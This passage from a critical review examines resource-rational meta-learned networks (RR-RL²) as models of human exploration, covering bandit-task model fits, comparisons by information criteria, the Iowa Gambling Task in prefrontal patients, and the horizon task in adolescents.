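Here the researchers fixed β, and the description length followed from it. In RR-RL² they set the description length and β follows, which makes it easier to give two networks the same limit in different tasks. The prior here was also different: a "horseshoe" distribution, which strongly favours weights close to zero. Binz and Endres cautiously called the resource a "hypothetical lower bound" on storage capacity.

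Binz and Endres also pointed out a second interpretation. Strengthening the penalty keeps the weights close to their prior, as having little data does in Bayesian inference. The networks could therefore differ in how much they can store or in how much experience they have had. Binz and Endres expected some participants to do better because they had met more problems of this kind.

RR-RL² maximises reward directly, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly, but the ambiguity remains. Binz and Schulz note that their objective can also be derived from a mathematical bound on how well a learner will do on tasks it has not seen, and they regard the two interpretations as complementary. For a psychologist they are quite different, because a person whose choices resemble those of a network with a low cap may have little capacity for such strategies or may have had little practice with them.

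Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, charge for two things at once. Their model consists of two recurrent networks of the same size. One produces a default policy π₀, and the other can override it with a policy π. Training maximises

E[reward] − λ × [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ],

where the first cost is the description length of the default network, calculated with the same kind of prior as in RR-RL². The second cost is the divergence between the two policies, so the model pays whenever it departs from its default. The weights of the overriding network are free.

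In one simulation the model learned to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and one goal came up more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the overriding network, the model always walked to the more frequent goal, much as some patients with damage to the front of the brain head for familiar places. RR-RL² has a single network, which has to fit everything it does within the cap, whether the situation is routine or unusual.

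### What the researcher still chooses

The researcher no longer specifies the exploration strategy. The training objective has no terms for averages, uncertainty bonuses or random draws from a belief. If a network explores in one of these ways, it does so because that behavior earned reward during training within the limit on computation.

Several other choices remain, and each can influence which strategy comes out:

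- the resource to be limited, here the precision of stored weights
- the architecture, which determines which strategies take few precise weights
- the prior over weights and the form of q, which set the price of each weight
- the training problems, including their length and the noise in their rewards

The prior over weights is the easiest of these to overlook. A standard normal prior would heavily penalize a strategy that depends on a few large weights, whereas the log-uniform prior penalizes large and small weights equally. There is no obvious psychological reason to prefer one to the other. Kingma and colleagues derived the log-uniform prior because it makes an existing engineering method mathematically consistent. A conclusion about human exploration would be more convincing if it held under several priors and architectures. The size of the cap is also not specified in advance, and Binz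 and Schulz estimate it separately for each person when fitting people's choices.

### Is storage a plausible human limit?

The claim that people lack the room to store a good bandit strategy seems doubtful at first. Taken at face value, 10,000 nats is about 1.8 kilobytes, and people remember far more than that about familiar places. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so the figure proves little, but it does put the burden of proof on those who think storage is the main limit. Short-term memory and time to think seem more pressing during a game. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that their model leaves out both constraints, and hope that future work will combine them in one framework.

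Storage is more plausible as a limit on how people acquire strategies. Evolution, development or practice has to produce each strategy and find its precise settings. People also need strategies for thousands of other tasks, so they may have little storage available for choosing between two slot machines. On this view, the limit is already in place before the experiment, and it should change slowly over years of development, or after an injury. If people explore differently as soon as an experimenter gives them less time, a limit on storage cannot by itself explain the change.

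Binz and Schulz also suggest that a short description may be an advantage in its own right, because simple strategies could carry over to new situations. The simulations by Moskovitz and colleagues give this some support. They trained models to reach certain goals in a small maze and then gave them new goals in the same maze. A model with a penalty on description length found the shortest paths sooner than one without. However, if people use simple strategies because these generalise well, they might do so even with unlimited storage, and their behaviour would no longer be evidence of a limit.

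### Putting the limit in a separate process

Sanborn, Yan and Tsvetkov (2024), in *Combining meta-learned models with process models of cognition*, one of the 22 commentaries, propose leaving the network unrestricted and putting the limit in a hand-written process model. They expect that explaining human biases by constraining networks will be unwieldy, because the effects of the constraints are hard to predict and training each new version takes a lot of computation. Process models have simple settings, such as the number of samples a person draws, and it is easier to see which experiment would distinguish between two of them.

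Their main example is a well-known error of judgement. People read a description of a dull, compulsive man called Bill and rate it more likely that he is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby than that he plays jazz for a hobby, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. People make this error more often when they choose between the statements than when they estimate each probability. Process models already account for many such details, but they have lacked a principled source for the probabilities they start from. A meta-learned network could supply one. A second model would then draw a few samples from the network's predictions and base its judgement on them. Researchers could change the number of samples without retraining the network.

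The same could be done for a bandit task. Suppose a trained network supplies the two beliefs from the earlier Thompson sampling example (averages of 5 and 4, standard deviations of 1 and 3). A separate process draws some values from each belief and chooses the option whose draws have the higher average. With one draw per option, this is Thompson sampling, which picks the worse-looking option about 38 percent of the time. That falls to 26 percent with four draws and 16 percent with ten. The effect of the limit is easy to understand and quick to calculate. But this process never gives an option a bonus for being uncertain. Changing the number of draws only changes how random its choices are, because the researcher wrote it that way.

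In their reply, Binz and colleagues call the proposal appealing. They agree that not having to retrain the network would be convenient, and they look forward to seeing how the two frameworks work together. The combination would give up the search for the best strategy within the limit, which they do not discuss.

The two-evening restaurant problem shows why this matters. When A serves a good meal 55 percent of the time, trying the unknown B first yields only about 0.008 more good meals on average, and only if the visitor uses the information on the second evening. If more than one in seven of the second choices are made at random, with either restaurant equally likely, it is better to start with A. A network trained with errors this frequent would learn not to explore here. An unrestricted network would still choose B first, because its training never included the errors that a separate process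 adds afterwards. If people have adapted to their own limits, a model like RR-RL² should predict their choices better in such cases. Otherwise, the combined model may well be more accurate.

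## Fits to people's individual choices in bandit tasks

Binz and Schulz first tested RR-RL² on human data from an experiment that the psychologist Samuel Gershman published in 2018. In it, 44 people each played 20 bandit games with two options and ten choices per game, for a total of 8,800 choices. The options' average payoffs were drawn anew for each game from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual payoffs varied around those averages. Binz and Schulz trained networks on games of this kind, using many different caps, and tested whether the networks predicted people's choices better than hand-written models did.

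### A regression with three weights

Gershman's analysis starts from an ideal observer, who uses Bayes' rule after every payoff to update an estimate Q and a standard deviation σ for the option just tried. Three quantities follow for options A and B:

- V = Q(A) − Q(B), the difference in estimated value
- RU = σ(A) − σ(B), the relative uncertainty
- TU = √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²), the total uncertainty

The probability of choosing A is then

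P(A) = Φ( w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns any number into a probability, for example 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. This is a probit regression, and Binz and Schulz call it the hybrid model.

The weight w₁ measures how closely choices follow the difference in value regardless of uncertainty, as in Boltzmann choice. A positive w₂ means that a person leans towards the more uncertain option, which is directed exploration. The weight w₃ measures how much more closely choices follow the difference in value when total uncertainty is low, as in Thompson sampling. Tomov and colleagues, who used the same regression, point out that it has exactly the form of the simplest combination of UCB and Thompson sampling. Setting some of the weights to zero gives the separate strategies.

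To see how the regression distinguishes them, suppose payoffs vary around an option's average with a variance of 10. A player tries A first and gets 11 points, which raises the estimate for A from 0 to 10 and lowers its standard deviation from 10 to about 3. The player then tries B and gets 5.5 points, which brings the estimate for B to 5 and its standard deviation to about 3 as well. The weights in the table are illustrative.

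| | After A pays 11 | After B then pays 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 5 |
| RU | −7.0 | 0 |
| V/TU | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Chance of A, Boltzmann-like (w₁ = 0.1) | 84% | 69% |
| Chance of A, UCB (w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.1) | 62% | 69% |
| Chance of A, Thompson sampling (w₃ = 1) | 83% | 88% |

The second payoff halves A's lead, so the Boltzmann-like player becomes less likely to choose A. The Thompson player becomes more likely to choose it, because total uncertainty has fallen even more than the lead. The UCB player does too, because B has lost its bonus for being unknown.

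Gershman found that people combined directed and random exploration. Larger samples show a similar mixture. Fan, Gershman and Phelps's *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration and underestimation of uncertainty* reports two studies with 985 people in which choices depended on relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and the difference in value.

### Which strategies appear at which description length

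Binz and Schulz trained networks with caps from 1 to 10,000 nats on games with two options and ten choices. They then estimated the three weights for each network by applying the same regression to its choices.

Between 1 and 100 nats, the networks' choices were noisy and Boltzmann-like, with an average regression weight of 0.15. The weight for Thompson sampling rose steadily from 100 nats to the largest cap. A minor Boltzmann-like influence remained up to 1,000 nats, with an average weight of 0.19. Above that, it faded and a minor UCB influence replaced it, with an average weight of 0.23.

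This order fits the idea that a learner needs more resources to track uncertainty than to compare averages. It is the most informative result of this analysis because nobody programmed it into the networks. It also suggests that people may use different strategies because they work within different limits.

The sizes of the regression weights are easy to misread because V and RU are in points, while V/TU has no unit. If Binz and Schulz entered the payoffs in points, a weight of 0.23 on relative uncertainty would lower the sum by 1.6 after A's first payoff in the example, which is enough to make B the likelier choice unless w₃ is above about 1.7. The same weight has no effect once the player has tried both options equally often. Directed exploration in these networks could therefore be strong on the second choice and nearly absent later.

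The Thompson-like pattern is also ambiguous. Total uncertainty falls during a game, so any player who explores first and then settles on the better option will tend to get a positive w₃. A Thompson player does this because its beliefs become more certain, while the Bayes-optimal policy does it partly because fewer choices remain in which information could be useful. The regression has no term for the number of choices left, so it cannot fully separate the two explanations. A rising w₃ at high caps may only mean that the networks were approaching the optimal policy, which doesn't need random draws.

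Binz and Schulz also plotted the regression weights of people and networks on a two-dimensional map that places similar sets of weights close to each other. The networks covered the range of human strategies reasonably well, but this comparison is only visual. In a similar map from 2019, Binz and Endres had found three groups among the same 44 people. Many were close to Thompson sampling and others mixed strategies, and the networks in that study did not match every group exactly.

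### How much better RR-RL² fits

To compare the models' predictions, Binz and Schulz calculated the probability that each model gave to every choice a person made, based on that person's earlier choices and payoffs in the game. They then adjusted for the number of parameters fitted to the person, using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L).

Here L is the probability of all the person's choices under the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of those parameters, and n is the number of choices, 200 per person. A lower BIC is better. Each extra parameter adds ln(200), or about 5.3 points, to the BIC, so it lowers the BIC overall only if it improves the fit by more than that.

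The hybrid model has three fitted parameters, its weights. RR-RL² has two. One is the cap C, which determines the network used for that person. The other is a lapse rate ε, the fraction of choices that the model treats as coin flips:

P(A) = (1 − ε) × (the network's probability of A) + 0.5 × ε.

RR-RL² fitted best over all participants, with a BIC of 5562.63 compared with 6158.91 for the hybrid model. The remaining models (Boltzmann-like choice, UCB, Thompson sampling and an unrestricted RL² network) fitted less well. RR-RL² was also the best model for 32 of the 44 people. Binz and Schulz found that its protected exceedance probability was close to 1. This is the probability that it is the best model for more people in the population than any other model, corrected for differences that could arise by chance. A sizeable minority of the population could still follow other strategies, as the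 other 12 participants may have done.

BIC grows with the amount of data, so a gap of 596 points is less extreme than it sounds. The study's appendix defines the penalty separately for each person, so the total includes 44 penalties for each parameter. Under this definition, the gap has two parts.

| | RR-RL² | Hybrid model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 5,563 | 6,159 | 596 |
| Penalty for parameters | 466 | 699 | 233 |
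| Misfit, −2 × ln(L) | 5,096 | 5,460 | 363 |
| Average probability of the actual choice | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.015 |

About 233 points, or 39 percent of the gap, come from the hybrid model's third parameter, and the other 363 reflect better predictions. The averages in the last row are geometric means because the probabilities are multiplied together. Both models predict much better than random guessing, which would score 0.5, and RR-RL² is slightly ahead.

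RR-RL² had a small advantage per choice, which added up over many choices. For the average person, the 200 choices taken together were about 60 times as probable under RR-RL² as under the hybrid model, before any penalty. This difference would be hard to notice by watching someone play.

Binz and Schulz reached the same conclusion using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 points per parameter instead of BIC's 5.3, so the result does not depend on BIC's heavier penalty. The AIC gap, calculated from the figures above, is about 451 points.

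### The lapse rate

Part of RR-RL²'s advantage may come from its lapse rate, which none of the hand-written models had. People sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention. A model without a lapse rate can give the resulting choice a tiny probability, and even one such choice greatly lowers the model's log likelihood.

Suppose the hybrid model gives a probability of 0.001 to three of a person's 200 choices and a probability close to 1 to each of the rest. Adding a lapse rate of 3 percent would raise the probability of each of the three choices to 0.016 and slightly lower the probability of the others, improving the log likelihood by about 5 nats overall. The average difference between RR-RL² and the hybrid model was only 4.1 nats per person. The example exaggerates the effect, because without a lapse rate the fitting procedure would choose smaller weights to avoid such extreme probabilities.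 Still, a few slips per person could affect the log likelihood as much as the whole difference between the models' predictions.

Other researchers have given hand-written models this allowance. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* describes a comparison of 12 models: UCB, Thompson sampling and a hybrid of the two, each with or without completely random choices and with or without a bonus for new options. According to *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, Thompson sampling with both additions best predicted held-out data in an earlier comparison of such models on another bandit task. Gershman's game doesn't introduce new options partway through, but the random choices could well matter there.

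The obvious control is Thompson sampling with a lapse rate, which would have two fitted parameters, as RR-RL² does. The lapse rate would have to improve the fit by more than 4.1 nats per person to match RR-RL², since Thompson sampling alone cannot fit better than the hybrid model that contains it. The full hybrid model with a lapse rate would have four parameters, so it would need a larger improvement, about 9.4 nats per person, to match RR-RL² under BIC.

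The lapse rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted RL² network also had one and still fitted worse than RR-RL². This is some evidence that the cap itself helps. But a lapse is equally likely however similar two options look, whereas people may err more often when options are close. A well-trained unrestricted network should choose almost deterministically, so even with a lapse rate it cannot reproduce this pattern well.

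RR-RL² averages the choices of ten networks with weights drawn from the same distribution. These networks are more likely to disagree when the decision is close, so the model's predictions are less certain there. An unrestricted network with Boltzmann noise added to its choices would therefore be a fairer comparison. If RR-RL² also predicted people's choices better than that model, there would be stronger evidence that their strategies reflect a computational limit rather than ordinary noise.

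Published accounts of the study disagree about how much single payoffs vary around an option's average, which could also affect the hand-written models. Binz and Schulz give a standard deviation of 1 point. For the same data, Binz and Endres give √10, or about 3.2 points, and a later reanalysis also uses a variance of 10. The smaller figure may be a misprint. If the calculations used it, the networks trained for an easier game than the one people played, and the hand-written models treated a single payoff as almost conclusive. In the example above, V/TU after both payoffs would be about 3.9 instead of 1.17, and Thompson sampling would choose A almost every time. The fitted weights could correct for some of this, but not all.

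### Choosing a network for each person

The BIC penalty for the cap C is 5.3 points, the same as for one regression weight. But choosing C means choosing among separately trained networks. Binz and Schulz list every whole number from 1 to 10,000 as a possible cap and 100 possible lapse rates, or a million combinations per person. Because training is partly random, two networks with nearly the same cap can also differ, and one may happen to fit a particular person's 200 choices.

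The worst case can be calculated by assuming that all 10,000 networks were equally likely candidates in advance and that only the chosen one fitted the person at all. The fair penalty for the choice would then be 2 × ln(10,000), or 18.4 points per person. Using this penalty for all 44 people would add 577 points to the BIC of RR-RL², leaving it 19 points ahead of the hybrid model.

The true penalty should be much lower than this, since networks with similar caps probably behave alike and many would fit a given person almost equally well. Selection among networks is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking by itself. However, the size of the lead is much less certain than the two published decimal places suggest, and in the worst case the lead is small enough that another handicap, such as the missing lapse rate, could erase it.

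Binz and Endres had used a safer method in 2019. They trained networks with six penalty strengths and averaged the probability of each person's choices over all six, instead of picking the best strength. The networks still fit the choices better than Thompson sampling, but only by 72.8 points on a scale comparable to BIC, or 1.7 points per person. They beat UCB by 5,391 points. The two studies trained their networks differently and compared them with different models, and the 2019 comparison did not include the hybrid model, so the smaller lead does not isolate the effect of averaging.

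In the 2019 study, networks with the fourth-strongest penalty were not the best fit for anyone, although stronger and weaker penalties were. Nine people were best described by networks with the second-strongest penalty, nine by those with the third, twenty by those with the fifth and six by those with the weakest. Binz and Endres could not explain this gap. It would be surprising if the fitted limit measured a capacity that varies smoothly between people, although 44 people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

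Predicting new choices would deal with most of these worries. A researcher could fit each person's cap and lapse rate to 15 of the 20 games and score the predictions for the other five. BIC and AIC only approximate such a test by counting parameters, so a parameter that may select among thousands of networks counts the same as any other. A stricter test would predict the choices of new people. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reports such a test on another task, with models fitted to two thirds of the participants and tested on the remaining third. The researchers also checked whether their procedure would identify the right model when they simulated data from each one. The same check would be useful for RR-RL² because its networks can resemble several of the hand-written strategies.

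### What RR-RL² captures that the hybrid model misses

Binz and Schulz used the hybrid model to describe what their networks do, and then found that the networks fit people better than the hybrid model. The better fit therefore probably comes from something that the hybrid model's three regression weights do not describe. It may come from the lapse rate, or from people changing their strategy during a game, which a network trained for exactly ten choices can also do.

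A later study of the same 44 people supports the second possibility. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) simulated players who followed a version of the hybrid model with changing weights. They trained a network to infer a player's current weights from the choices and payoffs so far, then applied it to the human data without further training. The network predicted people's choices better than a hybrid model with fixed weights (p < 0.05). Its predictive performance did not differ significantly from that of a network trained directly on human choices (p = 0.12).

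In easy games, where the options' true averages were at least 19 points apart, the estimated weights for both random and directed exploration declined as the game went on. In hard games, where the averages were at most 1 point apart, the weight for random exploration increased. People chose the better option 90 percent of the time in the easy games and 56 percent in the hard ones.

The fixed hybrid model is therefore a weaker benchmark than it appears, even though it was the best of the hand-written models. Ger and colleagues did not include RR-RL² in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the two improvements is larger or whether they capture the same thing. Their result is easier to interpret in one respect, because it keeps the familiar weights and shows when they change. RR-RL² could explain why the weights change, since a learner who wants the highest total from ten choices has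 good reason to explore less once one option is clearly better.

The comparison left out several plausible strategies. One analysis of the earlier Amsterdam bandit data had favoured win-stay lose-shift, and another had favoured forgetful learning with short-sighted planning. None of the hand-written rivals included a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward, which Ger and colleagues added when they modelled a different group of people. An RR-RL² network receives its own last choice as input, so it could develop such habits if they were useful within its limit.

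### From a better fit to optimal use of limited resources

Binz and colleagues ask why people combine directed and random exploration instead of using another strategy, and they present RR-RL² as an answer. A better fit than the tested rivals supports this answer only indirectly, because a poor strategy that nobody tested might fit even better.

A more direct test of optimality would compare fully trained networks with networks whose training was stopped early. Some of the early-stopped networks would earn as much reward as people do but fall short of the best possible strategy within their computational limit. If these networks fitted people's choices as well as the fully trained ones did, the data would support the claim that people resemble imperfect learning networks, but not the claim that people are optimal within a limit.

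The lapse rate also does not fit well with the hypothesis. Binz and Schulz add it after training, so the network never learns to allow for lapses, even though frequent lapses make exploring less worthwhile, as in the two-evening restaurant problem. The fitted model is therefore a strategy that would be optimal for someone who never lapses, with lapses added. This may matter little when ε is small, but for a person with a high lapse rate, the fitted model is no longer the best use of that person's resources.

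The fitted cap would mean more if it predicted something besides the choices used to estimate it. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* describes a suitable design. In that study, 236 people completed three bandit tasks, including one that Gershman introduced, and three tests of working memory, and 175 returned six weeks later. A researcher could use such data to test whether each person's C stays the same across sessions and whether a cap estimated from one bandit task predicts behaviour in another. C should be fairly stable over six weeks if it measures a limit on stored strategies, but not if it mostly reflects chance in 200 choices.

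### Free parameters and falsifiability

In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, one of the 22 commentaries, Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) object to meta-learned models on more general grounds. They write that such models have "immense numbers of free parameters (up to billions)", cannot be interpreted in cognitive terms and are hard to falsify. If this were right, a good fit to 8,800 choices would mean little, because a flexible enough model can fit almost anything.

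Vriens and colleagues prefer to let meta-learning adjust only a few settings of a model whose structure comes from neuroscience. In their example, one module represents a region at the front of the brain that monitors the rate of reward. When the rate drops, this module can increase dopamine and norepinephrine, which improves the performance of other modules but carries a penalty. The model learns when the improvement is worth the penalty. They argue that this approach yields predictions about brain activity and neurotransmitters as well as behaviour.

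In *Meta-learning*, their reply to the commentaries, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) answer that the weights are not free parameters in the usual sense, because training sets them to maximise performance on the task without any human data. This is true of RR-RL², whose tens of thousands of weights were not fitted to any participant's choices. Each person's data determined only C and ε, one parameter fewer than in the hybrid model.

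The reply on falsifiability is also largely convincing for individual models. Binz and colleagues note that each model can be compared with alternatives and rejected, but concede that the framework as a whole is harder to falsify. RR-RL² rules out some behaviour. In the analysis of Gershman's task, directed exploration appeared only at caps where the Thompson-like weight was already substantial. If many people had strongly preferred uncertain options but been insensitive to total uncertainty, that would have been evidence against the model.

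The objection that the networks are hard to interpret is stronger. The hybrid model's weights have a meaning before anyone fits them, whereas Binz and Schulz had to fit a hand-written model to the networks' behaviour to find out what the networks were doing. That hand-written model does not explain the networks' advantage.

Neither BIC nor the reply accounts for a researcher's freedom to change the architecture, the prior over weights or the training problems after seeing how well a network matches people, as Binz and Schulz did with the payoff noise in their analysis of adolescents. This is less of a problem for the analysis of Gershman's data than for most, because the experimenter had already fixed the distribution of games, but the resource and the prior over weights still had to be chosen. Fixing these choices in advance and applying the same networks to a new group of players would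 show how much of the fit depends on those choices.

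## Comparisons with brain-injured patients and adolescents

When Binz and Schulz fit their model to adults' choices, they inferred each person's cap from the same behaviour that the model has to explain. A more direct test would change someone's resources and check whether exploration changes as the networks predict, but people can't be told to use an algorithm with a shorter description length. Binz and Schulz therefore turned to patients with brain damage, who may have lost some resources, and adolescents, who may still be gaining them. For each group, they took one published experiment and tested whether changing the cap reproduced its main result.

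### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced this task in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* to study patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. After the injury, these patients repeatedly made decisions that harmed them, although their general intellect was intact. One of them, known as E.V.R., had normal working memory and a perfect score on a standard test of flexible problem-solving.

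The task is a bandit with four decks of cards. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this.

| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
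| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore lose $25 per card on average, and C and D gain $25. The 44 healthy participants tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then moved mostly to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients began the same way but kept returning to A and B, and took more cards from them than from C and D overall. The patients did no better when Bechara and colleagues retested them over several months, whereas healthy participants improved with repetition.

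The patients took fewer than half their cards from the good decks, which is worse than chance. Enough noise would make any model perform poorly, but noise alone would not produce a preference for the bad decks.

### How the networks come to prefer the bad decks

The participants met only one bandit problem, so Binz and Schulz had no distribution of problems to copy from the experiment. They had to invent one for training. In their version, each deck had:

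- a fixed gain between 0 and 150 points
- an average loss per card between 0 and 150 points
- a chance between 5 and 95 percent that a card carried a loss
- some extra noise in the losses, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

All values in each range were equally likely. The networks were also trained on games that had a 10 percent chance of ending after each card, to reflect that participants did not know how long the game would last.

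On the Iowa decks, networks with high caps chose mostly from C and D. When the cap was low enough, they chose mostly from A and B, as the patients had. Binz and Schulz attribute this to a difference in how hard gains and losses are to learn. The gain is the same on every card in a deck, but the losses are irregular and have to be averaged over many cards. A network with few resources does best to use them for learning the gains, and it then overrates A and B, which pay 100 per card.

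This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on the invented problems. Because Binz and Schulz drew gains and losses independently, the deck with the higher gain was the better of any two 75 percent of the time. The rule of always taking the deck with the highest gain works very well for a learner with little storage, since it would have earned 45 points per card on average, about 70 percent of the 64 available to someone who knew the best deck from the start.

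In the Iowa task, higher gains come with even higher losses, so the same rule picks a bad deck every time. If the training problems had shared this feature, networks with low caps might have learned to avoid decks with high gains. The simulation therefore shows that preferring the bad decks can result from using limited resources well, provided the learner expects gains and losses to be unrelated. The experiment doesn't show whether the patients expected this.

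### What the patients did after a loss

Binz and Schulz compared the proportion of cards drawn from good and bad decks over the whole game. Bechara and colleagues reported more detail, some of which fits the explanation less well. After a large loss, the patients avoided the deck for a while, just as healthy people did, but returned to it after a few more cards. They evidently noticed losses and reacted to them. A network that ignores losses would not avoid the deck at all, but one whose memory of a loss fades quickly might behave like the patients. The low-cap networks' card-by-card choices would show which pattern they follow.

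Another observation by Bechara and colleagues fits better. They considered whether the patients were too sensitive to reward, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. To decide between these explanations, they made a version of the task in which the punishment was immediate and the reward delayed. The review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that healthy people learned to prefer the good decks in this version too, while the patients still favoured the bad ones. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate prospects, whether good or bad, guided the patients.

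Binz and Schulz's account could explain this result if the immediate amount is also the steady one. A learner with few resources would then be guided by the steady losses, neglect the irregular gains, and again choose badly. Binz and Schulz did not simulate this version, which would have needed new training problems with steady losses. It would be a good test of their account because it reverses the roles of gain and loss.

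Caring too little about the future is also not enough to explain the patients' choices. The next card from deck C is worth $50 more on average than the next card from deck A, so even someone who cares only about the next card should prefer C once they know the averages. The patients must have had some difficulty learning or using the averages.

That difficulty may have been in changing their minds. In the original task, the bad deck with infrequent losses produces its large losses relatively late, as *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out. The deck looks good at first, and the player has to reverse that impression. Patients with ventromedial damage are often poor at such reversals. *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (Fellows and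 Farah, 2005) also describes the task as overcoming an initial attraction to the high-paying decks, and notes that the fundamental impairment behind the patients' choices had yet to be established.

In the simulation, Binz and Schulz shuffled the payoffs within each block of ten trials, so the large loss could come early and the first draws were less misleading. If patients mainly have trouble with reversal, they should do much better on shuffled decks. The low-cap networks would then reproduce the deficit in a version of the task where patients don't have it.

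It is also unclear what resource the patients had lost. Bechara and colleagues tested nine people with damage to other parts of the brain, several of whom had memory defects, and found that they played as well as healthy people. The cap would therefore have to describe something more specific than general brain capacity, such as the storage available for strategies of this kind.

Binz and Schulz trained each low-cap network under its limit from the beginning, so its strategy suits its resources. The patients, however, had presumably acquired their strategies with an intact brain and then lost part of it. Deleting or blurring weights in a network trained with a high cap would be a closer analogy. If such a network merely became erratic, while one trained with a low cap preferred the bad decks, the results would suggest that patients had adapted to their injury. That is a much stronger claim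 than that the injury reduced their resources.

### The horizon task

Binz and Schulz could train networks for the comparison with adolescents on the games that people had played, so they didn't need to invent problems. In *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*, Somerville, Sasse and colleagues (2017) tested people aged 12 to 28 on the horizon task, a two-option bandit that separates directed from random exploration. Binz and Schulz report 147 participants, while the original abstract reports 149. Each person played 160 games.

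In an ordinary bandit game, people soon choose the better-looking option more often, so they know less about the other one. When they pick the other option, it is hard to tell whether they wanted information or made an error. The horizon task avoids this by dictating the first four choices. In half of the conditions, the player tries one option once and the other three times, which makes the option tried once more uncertain. In the other half, the player tries each option twice, so the two are equally uncertain.

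The player then has either one free choice or six, and knows which. One option pays an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other averages between 4 and 30 points more or less. Individual payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because players have received the same amount of information in short and long games up to that point.

The two measures are simple proportions:

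- **Directed exploration** is choosing the option seen only once, in games with unequal information.
- **Random exploration** is choosing the option with the lower average so far, in games with equal information.

Exploration is "strategic" if people explore more when six choices remain than when only one does. Suppose someone picks the lesser-known option in 35 percent of games with one choice left and 50 percent of games with six. The 35 percent may reflect a general liking for the unknown, since information gained from the last choice can't be used. The extra 15 percentage points are strategic directed exploration.

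Somerville and colleagues found that strategic directed exploration emerged during adolescence, then stayed level into early adulthood. Strategic random exploration was about the same at all ages. Robert Wilson, one of the researchers, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Teens, young adults explore differently* (2017) that the change might be related to the prefrontal cortex, which develops through adolescence. He added, however, that "we have no direct evidence for that in this paper".

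### The same pattern in the networks

Binz and Schulz trained networks with description lengths capped at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 nats. Each network received the length of the game as an extra input and observed the results of the four dictated choices before making its own. Binz and Schulz then repeated the original statistical analysis with description length in place of age.

| Effect in the networks | Directed exploration | Random exploration |
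|---|---|---|
| More exploration in long games | F = 56.50, p < 0.001 | F = 6.80, p = 0.01 |
| Larger difference between long and short games at higher caps | F = 17.48, p < 0.001 | F = 0.02, p = 0.89 |

The second row corresponds to development. As the cap rose, the difference between long and short games grew for the networks' directed exploration but not for their random exploration. People show the same qualitative pattern. This match is more impressive than the one with the patients, because the experiment kept the training problems the same and the match involves both a measure that changes and one that doesn't.

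The p-values are a poor measure of how good the match is, because they depend partly on the number of networks. A modeller can train as many networks as computing time allows, whereas a psychologist can recruit only so many adolescents. The analysis used about 100 networks. With the same effect size, F for the directed effect would be about 4.1 with 25 networks, which is barely significant, and about 180 with 1,000. The share of variation that the effect explains, which was 6 percent, is a more useful measure.

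Binz and Schulz report that this effect was only about half as large as the corresponding effect of age in people. They suspected that people expect noisier rewards than the task delivers and therefore explore more. To test this, they retrained the networks with the standard deviation of the payoffs raised from 8 points to 12. The effect grew but was still smaller than in people, so they concluded that other, unknown factors contribute to the development of strategic directed exploration.

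But the size of the gap is hard to interpret because nobody knows which cap corresponds to which age. The effect of description length depends on the range of caps in the analysis, just as the effect of age would be smaller in a sample limited to 16- to 18-year-olds. Binz and Schulz could have estimated a cap for each adolescent from individual choices, as they did for the adults in Gershman's experiment. If the fitted caps rose with age and levelled off around adulthood, that would be much better evidence for a growing resource than a similarity between two trends.

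People also chose the lower-average option more often than the networks did, in short games as well as long ones. Binz and Schulz suggest correcting this by adding a lapse rate, a fixed probability of choosing at random, to the networks. That would make the networks choose the lower-average option more often overall, but it would also shrink every difference between long and short games, including the directed effect, which is already too small. If 20 percent of choices were random, a difference of 15 percentage points would become 12.

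Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) cite a calculation of the optimal policy for this task in an article on ageing, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*. The policy gives the lesser-known option a bonus of 3 points in long games and no bonus in short games, and it never chooses at random. Networks with higher caps should therefore lose their strategic random exploration as they approach the optimum, but oddly, the analysis found no such trend. One possible reason is that the reward signal is too weak to perfect a single choice in a long game. If so, some of the similarity to people comes from imperfect training rather than from the best use of limited storage.

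*Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* reports that when the payoffs of the options drifted over time, networks with more capacity explored more in a directed way and less at random. Directed exploration thus increases with capacity in more than one kind of network and task, but random exploration may stay constant, whatever the network's capacity, only in the horizon task.

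### Capacity or experience

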